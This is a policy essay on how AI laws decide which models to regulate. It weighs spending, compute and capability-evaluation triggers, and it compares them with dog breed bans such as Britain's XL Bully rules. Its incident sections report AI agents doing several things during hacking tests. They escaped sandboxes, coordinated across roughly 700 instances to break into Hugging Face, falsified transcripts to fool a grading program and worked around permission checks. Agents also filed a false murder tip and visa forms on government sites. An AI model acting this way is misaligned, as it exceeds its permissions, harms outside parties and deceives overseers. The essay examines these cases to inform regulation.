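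They also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. If the rule already covers a developer because of its spending, finding a danger doesn't change whether it is regulated.

One objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that companies could split their spending between subsidiaries. The two reply that courts already deal with such tricks in banking and labour law, and that the tricks would be easy to spot among so few firms.

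They argue that the leading firms would still need special rules if dangerous capabilities spread to companies that spend far less, but they admit that they have no very good answer for those companies. Distillation and better training methods make this a serious gap. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it might do so even if the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

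A rule triggered by spending also regulates by category, and spending is less informative than compute about any particular model. Dog campaigners who want to regulate owners usually mean irresponsible owners, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would cover careful and reckless companies alike. That matters less if the duties are light, such as regularly reporting new capabilities and the precautions taken.

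They also consider a compromise in which training one model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the rules. California's law already partly does this, because it uses compute to decide which developers it covers. The compromise would cover a large developer's small models, such as o3-mini, but not a similar model from a company that had never trained a large one.

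## How reliable capability evaluations are as triggers

Compute alone cannot show which models are dangerous, so the leading developers also test their models. Their safety frameworks set out what they will do once a model reaches a given level of ability. The tests are fairly good at measuring what a model can do, but much worse at predicting how much harm would follow. The developer usually makes the final decision using its own judgement. Test results are therefore a better reason to require precautions than to ban a model automatically.

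### From a threat to a safeguard

A safety framework starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI model to cause a disaster, or how the model could cause one itself. The developer then works out which abilities would let a model make that disaster much more likely, and this level of ability is the *capability threshold*. The developer chooses tests that should reveal the ability, runs them, and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the framework requires safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

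*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds for capability, compute and risk. It proposes using compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also do. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

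A risk threshold is the ideal trigger in theory, because people care about risk. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds.

Suppose a government will accept a 0.1% chance each year that a model enables a mass-casualty attack, and ten groups a year attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.01 percentage points. If safeguards stop nine groups in ten from getting the model's help, the limit rises to about 0.1 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model exceeds that limit.

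Nobody knows how many groups would try, and if 100 tried instead of ten, the limit would have to be ten times as strict. No practical test could detect such a small change in the chance of success. Developers therefore tend to describe their thresholds in words.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2.

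| Step | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Someone with basic technical training makes a known weapon | A well-funded team develops a new weapon |
| Capability threshold | The model gives that person significant help | The model can replace the rare experts the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Main tests | Virology questions and planning tasks | Exercises with human experts, and biological design tasks |
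| Judgement | Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching it (September 2026) | Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it (November 2026) |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests, checks on who gets an exemption, and security against theft | None required, though Anthropic has restricted some advanced biology research anyway |

Anthropic made both judgements itself, although outside experts supplied some of the evidence. It explains them in system cards, its published reports on the testing of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 relies partly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, whose results differed only modestly.

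Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic concluded only that the model might have crossed CB-1 and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The evidence on CB-2 depends more on expert opinion. Biology experts used Mythos 5.1 to develop attack scenarios and rated how much it helped. Their median score was 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved them time and filled gaps in their knowledge. No expert gave it a 4, which would have meant that it helped about as much as a world-leading specialist.

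Mythos 5.1 did better in some automated tests. When analysing and designing RNA sequences, it roughly matched the best of 57 human specialists. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision. It kept the model below CB-2 because the human exercises revealed weaknesses such as unoriginal ideas, overoptimistic plans and guesses presented as facts.

Mythos 5.2 was somewhat better again. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model made subtle mistakes of judgement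 throughout.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to make clear what result would have changed its decision. Without a pass mark, CB-2 is what Kaplow calls a standard, and the company that has to meet it also interprets it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

### Tests that overstate the danger

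A model may answer questions about viruses well but be little help to someone in a laboratory. A test based on those questions would then produce a false positive. The best evidence that this happens comes from a randomised trial.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling part of the work of producing a virus. The novices averaged less than 5 out of 30 on a scale of laboratory experience. Half could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

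So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or nearly tripling it. A trial would need more than 600 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

The results for individual tasks suggest that AI may have helped a little. In cell culture (growing cells in the laboratory), 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62.

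*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. The exception was a set of long virology problems, on which people with and without AI scored about the same.

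The two studies used different tasks and participants, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, they suggest that computer-based tests exaggerate how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory, where success also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

The trial tested models more than a year older than current ones, so it cannot show how much current models would help. It also does not show what a trained biologist, or a group with a year to practise, could do with AI. Researchers would have to repeat the trial to measure the effect of newer models, and by the time they published the results, developers would probably have released better ones.

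Overstating the danger leads to safeguards that block harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic was right that this was safe, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

### Tests that miss an ability

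A test can also fail to draw out an ability the model has. This false negative is usually more dangerous, since the developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs.

Safety training can make a model seem less capable than it is, because a model that refuses dangerous requests will score badly on dangerous tasks even if an attacker could get around the refusals. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the usual safeguards. This version still refused or underperformed on a few tasks. Anthropic also suspects that the helpful-only version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released model, although the released model had similar weaknesses. Some of the evidence that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 may therefore reflect the weaknesses of the version tested.

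Results also depend on how the model is tested. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 more time and eight graded reports from earlier attempts at the RNA task, it did better on every measure. Better software and instructions also reduced some of the weaknesses that human testers found. The Mythos 5.2 exercise lasted 16 hours, but a serious attacker could spend months learning to get the most out of a model.

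Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Abilities are also becoming harder to measure as models improve. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, rates models by their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, which were mostly software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, so a test that the best models struggle with now may be too easy a year later.

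Evaluators can write harder tests, but long tasks are difficult to calibrate because someone has to work out how long they would take people. Many important abilities also involve tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks can reveal weaknesses that coding tests miss, but the results depend partly on who marks them.

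Anthropic's recent models beat the best human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, so the company no longer gives those tests much weight and did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It also plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that evades the checks gene-synthesis companies use. Anthropic says the automatic marking may accept designs that would not work and reject some valid approaches, so the test could either overstate or understate a model's ability.

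### Testing what models tend to do

Capability tests do not measure how a model tends to behave, so Anthropic also runs an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far on this audit. It therefore scored better than Mythos 5.1, although the two models have similar abilities and a rule based on capability alone would treat them much alike. Because the same company developed both, this difference is a reason to test each model even under a law that regulates developers.

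The audit resembles a temperament test and has some of the same limits. Anthropic chose the scenarios, and different ones might produce a different ranking. Good behaviour in a simulation also does not guarantee good behaviour in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. A million responses could still include nearly 100 cases, though Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

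### Should the results be legally binding?

Under the laws in California and New York, large developers choose their own thresholds. A law could instead set the threshold and specify what must happen when a model crosses it. The main argument for doing so is that a company under commercial pressure has a reason to move a threshold as its models approach it.

Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2 in 2026. The earlier version covered models that could significantly help people develop new weapons, while the current one covers models that can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and that Anthropic was wrong to call the change a clarification. Mowshowitz is right that the change weakened the commitment, because a model could give a weapons team a great deal of help without replacing its best expert. However,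 a more precise definition may be easier to test.

Binding thresholds would also apply equally to every company, including those that test little. Koessler and colleagues argue that when limits are set in advance, a company finds it harder to persuade itself that a particular risk is acceptable and is more likely to act on the results. They think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear.

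To use evaluations as triggers, lawmakers would have to define danger precisely enough for a court, which is difficult in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the dangerous level of ability was easier to define in cybersecurity, where a model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and use that code directly. A biological attack would also need materials and laboratory work, so it is less clear which ability matters most.

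A law that fixed a score on a named test would go out of date quickly. For example, a law restricting any model that beat human experts at virology questions would have covered Mythos 5.1, which scored more than twice the experts' average. Yet the biology experts who worked with the model found it only moderately helpful. Without regular updates, such a rule would eventually cover most new models and work, in practice, as a category trigger.

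High stakes can also distort test results. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates. Capability tests create a similar incentive, because a developer has little reason to help its model do its best if scoring above the threshold means losing the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies may avoid looking for dangers. Making the tests compulsory weakens that objection, but a company could still do them badly.

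These problems matter most when a test result automatically triggers a ban. It would be safer for a law to require developers to run tests, give a regulator the full results and explain their decision. The law could require modest precautions after a worrying result, and stronger evidence before the model is withdrawn. A mistaken result would then do the developer much less harm.

Several levels of warning would suit this approach. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to CB-2, even though it judged that the models fell short of that threshold. The article proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding intermediate levels for models that remove some of the obstacles to making a weapon. If these levels were written into law, less cautious companies would have to do what Anthropic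 did voluntarily.

### Who should run the tests

Developers know their models best, have the computing power to test them throughout training, and can keep dangerous findings confidential. But they also profit from releasing the model, so a developer that writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result has a conflict of interest, as a dog's owner would if they designed and marked the dog's temperament test.

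Anthropic says the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release. For Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and made the final decision. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of that decision, calls for third-party tests and an independent judgement of the risk.

A dispute over another of Anthropic's thresholds shows why access to the evidence also matters. The company's framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, defined as roughly doubling the pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's work about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. The estimate is too close to the threshold and too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

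In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that it has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and then decided that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger it. Mowshowitz disputes that decision.

Outsiders cannot easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

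A regulator could receive such evidence in confidence. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate models itself, but no government needs to repeat every test. Developers could run the routine tests, and independent evaluators could repeat the most important tests on versions of the model without safeguards. The evaluators should report directly to the regulator, and the developer should not be able to choose which of their findings the regulator sees.

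## What AI incidents have triggered so far

During 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computers. By early December, governments had responded with subpoenas, requests for information and a lawsuit, mostly under consumer protection laws that are much older than AI. The companies changed their practices before any regulator could make them. The incidents exposed behaviour that no compute figure could have revealed, but usually only after an agent had reached someone else's systems.

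### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from a family of models that OpenAI sells, and the other was a research model that it never meant to release. Both ran as agents without some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products, in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet.

The agents got out and, according to OpenAI's technical report, used login credentials that people had left exposed online, copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its systems.

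METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how so many agents became involved. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the program that marked the test. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how that program worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers but wrongly believed the program would check how they got them.

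OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads back to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
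| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

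OpenAI fixed the flaws it found on 5 July and reported them to the software's maker, but the tests were running again two days later. In its report, OpenAI admits that leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. An incident trigger that covered near misses, as Multnomah County's covers loose dogs that threaten people, could have applied before Hugging Face was harmed.

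Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI made the connection three days later, after agents had attacked its own systems. By then the break-in had been over for a week. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

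OpenAI has since promised better-isolated tests, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It shut down the research model without an order from a regulator, so the company applied this incident trigger to itself. The trigger was strong because OpenAI also stopped work on models derived from that one.

### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models, and on 9 September it disclosed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The fourth break-in happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it for about seven months.

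The mistake only partly excuses the model. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was more likely to do real harm and still attacked. In Claude's favour, Anthropic reports that each case involved a single agent, none tried to hide what it had done, and some tried to stop the task.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had worked around limits on access to data, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and that it briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

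In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site on 18 July, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Claude was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One of them had the police form for tips about murders, which Claude filled in as if it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

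Philadelphia police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) quotes them calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Going by the dates, the delay was 81 days. The harm was trivial because a spam filter caught the tip. If it had reached a detective, it could have wasted police time or cast suspicion on someone innocent.

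Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but the police had the false tip in their records for almost 12 weeks without knowing that an AI model had written it. An incident trigger that relies on victims to complain would work in the first case but fail in the second, much as dog laws fail when nobody reports a bite.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and changed its training to discourage Claude from working around restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

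Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, and that a White House task force then told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. If this is accurate, the demand is broader than California's or New York's. But it is not a law, and it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

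### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

American authorities moved first against OpenAI. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company in early August to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed with a subpoena on 24 August, and California served one on 30 September.

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is relying on its general power to examine unfair or deceptive business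 practices, because it has no special power over AI models.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were secure while running dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

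Liability does little to prevent harm that nobody can anticipate, so it also matters whether the attack was foreseeable. But by 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents leave the sandbox and take over a piece of internal software. The threat of liability would probably influence a company that had seen this, even if it could not have influenced anyone in April.

OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also cited the detailed reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's disclosures partly support the first point, but they are not evidence against the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

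The court orders California wants against OpenAI may matter more than the fines, because an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would affect every later test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the fines would total about $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

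Deception claims are limited as a way of regulating AI safety because they depend on what the company promised. A developer that had said nothing about its testing would be harder to sue for misleading the public, however careless it was. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, but a court would have to treat a company's experiments as an interference with the public's rights, which is a less familiar use of nuisance law.

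### Did anyone file an incident report?

California's SB 53 was already in force in July, but it is not obvious that its incident-reporting duty covered the break-in. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the duty could have applied only under the law's category for a model that deceives its developer.

SB 53's deception provision arguably covers METR's finding that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in an attempt to fool the marking program. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this test was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI could answer that fooling a marking program is different from getting around its controls, or that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The false murder tip would not count under any reading of the provision.

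Outsiders cannot easily find out whether either company filed a report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives them, must publish an anonymised summary each year starting in January 2027. New York's reporting duty also begins then, so there is no official summary of AI incidents under either law yet.

OpenAI told the public about the break-in one day after making the connection, so the deadline was not the main problem. The definition was a bigger problem, because agents took over internal software in June and early July without injuring anyone. A law that waits for injury or catastrophic risk would probably have given the state no warning.

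### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission has powers designed for AI but may not be able to use them here. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

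The obstacle is Article 2 of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening research that might never lead to a product. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these incidents, since the agents were taking part in tests and OpenAI's research model was never going on sale. If they are right, the Commission could fine a company for a chatbot's bad behaviour but not for a break-in during a test.

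The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit seems to be meant for planned trials, such as trying out a system on actual customers. OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face, so the exemption may still apply even though the incident involved Hugging Face's computers.

There is a good argument that the safety duties cover tests run before release if the company later sells the model. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The reference to development would achieve little if the duties began only at release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. It is much harder to apply the duties to a model that the company only ever uses internally.

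The exemption is also weaker for models already on the market. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been out for months when it sent the false tip. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe when the hacking tests ran, those tests were not all "pre-release" either. The Commission could therefore have jurisdiction over only some of the agents in the break-in, although they shared messages and worked together.

If the exemption covers internal testing, the Act does not apply during the period when models are in some ways most dangerous. Developers often test models without their usual safeguards.

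### Would a compute rule have covered these models?

OpenAI does not publish how much compute it uses to train its models. Training GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly took more than the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations and may well have taken more than California's 10<sup>26</sup>. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, so a compute rule would probably treat the two alike.

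The two models behaved differently. OpenAI says the research model drove most of the attack, and attributes this to training that encouraged it to persist with difficult tasks and work with other agents. Some of that training happened while agents had unintended access to the internet and to each other's messages, so the model may have learned this behaviour then. OpenAI has not said how many agents ran on each model, and the research model may have played a larger role partly because more agents ran on it. Even so, a regulator who knew only the compute figures would have had no reason to watch one model more closely than the other.

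Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. Its compute is also undisclosed, but a rule that ranked Anthropic's models by compute would have put Haiku 4.5 near the bottom. A capability test would probably not have flagged the model either, since filling in a web form takes no more skill than spreading rumours about a programmer.

But a compute threshold can cover two models without distinguishing between them. Its inability to identify the worst-behaved model matters little for a precaution that every powerful model needs. For example, a category trigger could have required every large model to have a properly tested sandbox before any hacking test began. That rule would have applied in May, before the first warning, while the incident triggers in current law had nothing to act on until later.

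The incidents also complicate the case for evaluation triggers. OpenAI's break-in and all four of Anthropic's happened during tests of hacking ability, which are the tests an evaluation trigger depends on. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5, so moving the tests to a government laboratory would not remove the danger. A law that requires more testing should therefore also set rules for containing the tests.

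### Who controls the evidence

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible for them. The main exception is METR's investigation, for which two staff members and a contractor spent only six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on its own systems, and it could remove any non-public information from the report.

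METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report, and praises the company for sharing more than a thousand transcripts. METR also discloses that, while drafting the report, it considered that a harsh one might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its findings, but an investigator who needs an invitation is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of entry.

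Hugging Face's own investigation had suggested that the attacking agents wanted the answers to a test. METR's access let it read the agents' reasoning, and it concluded that they were more interested in how the test was marked. A victim's computer records can show what an intruder took but seldom why. When the intruder is an AI model, the reason helps to determine what needs fixing.

METR has since called for deeper access in future cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Subpoenas can compel some of this access, but slowly. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

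### Why the cases do not give a rate

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua says the company had made 27 of those cases public. Anthropic has reported four break-ins. These counts are a poor measure of whose models are more dangerous, because losing control of an agent is a much broader category than breaking into someone's computer, and the two companies may have run very different numbers of tests.

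An incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted, as two searches by Anthropic show. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three break-ins, or one in 47,000. The later search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four break-ins in total, or one in 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, although Claude had not become safer. Most of the added transcripts probably gave it little opportunity to attack anyone.

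The number of incidents is hardly more certain than the number of opportunities. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700, but the agents recruited each other, so counting 700 independent cases would be misleading. The first search missed the fourth break-in because it left out some transcripts of runs with internet access. In the later search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter had flagged, and any case this search overlooked is still missing from the count.

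Self-reporting biases incident counts, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more incidents than one that waits for complaints. Dog-bite reports have a similar bias and tend to rise where animal control officers are active. A regulator that restricted models according to the number of reported incidents would punish the companies that looked hardest. To calculate a meaningful rate, the regulator would need every developer to use the same definition of an incident and to report how many tests gave a model the chance to cause one. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to report the number of such tests.

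## Evasion and enforcement costs in dog and AI regulation

Britain's XL Bully ban covered more than five times as many dogs as officials had estimated, and police bills for kennels and vets rose steeply after it began. There is less evidence for the common claim that owners get around breed bans by switching to other powerful dogs. AI rules are too new for comparable records to exist, since the European Commission could not enforce the EU's safety duties until August 2026 and New York's law has not yet taken effect. AI developers have several ways to stay under a compute threshold, and some already build models in those ways, but apparently to save money or do research, not to avoid regulation.

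### Counting the banned dogs

Before the ban, Defra estimated that the UK had 10,000 XL Bullies. Owners then submitted 67,631 applications to keep one, some of them duplicates or invalid, and Defra issued 57,223 certificates. The UK government says officials based the estimate on talks with vets, welfare groups and microchipping businesses, on pet sales websites and on visits to kennels. These sources could not make up for the lack of a register, and Britain had no legal definition of an XL Bully until late 2023.

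Nobody knows how many owners never applied. Vet Times (2024) reported that a survey by PDSA, a veterinary charity, suggested there might be seven times as many XL Bullies as previously thought. If the comparison was with Defra's figure of 10,000, there were about 70,000 dogs, roughly 13,000 more than the number of certificates. Some of those would have been living legally in Scotland or Northern Ireland. A slight error in the survey would also change the total by thousands, because XL Bullies are such a small share of all dogs.

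The same survey suggested that the UK has 12,000 dogs of another breed that has been illegal for three decades. In January 2025 the official index held only 2,715 exempt dogs of the longer-banned types, nearly all of them pit bulls, according to Defra figures. If the survey is right, owners were keeping more than three-quarters of the 12,000 illegally.

Ireland, by contrast, received fewer applications than expected. The Irish Times' *Just 142 applications for exemptions made ahead of XL bully ban* (2025) reported that figure less than three weeks before the Irish ban took full effect, when estimates put the number of dogs in the thousands. Councils had granted 1,440 certificates by October 2025, according to The Echo's *13 XL bully dogs put down in Cork since breed ban introduced*. Either many Irish owners ignored the law or the estimates were too high, and the number of certificates alone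 cannot show which.

Registering a dog does not guarantee that its owner meets the conditions. In England and Wales, 12,064 XL Bullies had to be neutered by deadlines in December 2024 or June 2025, according to Defra. The department later said it had accepted confirmations for 6,813, or about 56% of them. Some of the other dogs may have died, and some owners may have had their dogs neutered without confirming it.

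Defra had no XL Bully owners on record as breaching the insurance condition in January 2025, but this is weak evidence of compliance because a month earlier the department had stopped requiring owners to send proof each year. It also knew of only about 900 exempt dogs that had died since the start of 2024, or 1.5% of the total. If dogs live for about ten years, closer to 10% should die in a typical year. The XL Bullies may be unusually young, but many owners probably also don't report deaths. If so, the index will increasingly overstate how many of these dogs are alive.

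### What the police paid

Police forces in England and Wales spent £4 million on kennels and vets for seized dogs in 2018. They spent more than £11 million between February and September 2024, according to BBC News' *XL bully ban a 'huge burden' on policing, chiefs say*. Police chiefs expected the bill to reach £25 million by the end of April 2025, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *500% increase in police costs for dealing with dangerous dogs*. The rise since 2018 includes any increase from before the XL bully ban.

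Most of the cost comes from keeping seized dogs until their cases reach court. Police forces seized 4,586 suspected unregistered banned dogs between February and September 2024, and each cost about £1,000 a month to keep, according to The Independent. Dividing the £11 million by the number of dogs gives about £2,400 each, but this is only a rough guide because the total includes dogs seized for other reasons and many cases were still open.

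The kennel costs do not include half a million pounds of overtime, or spending on new vehicles and training. England and Wales had 120 specialist dog officers before the ban. Forces trained another 100 and planned to train 40 more, which took some dog handlers away from other work.

The government later contributed £9.5 million towards kennels and vets. If the forecast was right, that would cover less than 40% of one year's bill, and the rest would come out of police budgets.

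Compensation was much cheaper. Owners who gave up their dogs before the deadline could have them put down and claim money from Defra, but they did so for only 406 dogs. By March 2024 the department had paid £63,000 on 326 claims, or about £190 each. According to The Independent's *Number of dog attacks rose after XL Bully ban*, the police also spent £340,000 in vets' fees putting down 848 dogs that owners had surrendered. Nobody assessed whether any of these dogs was dangerous.

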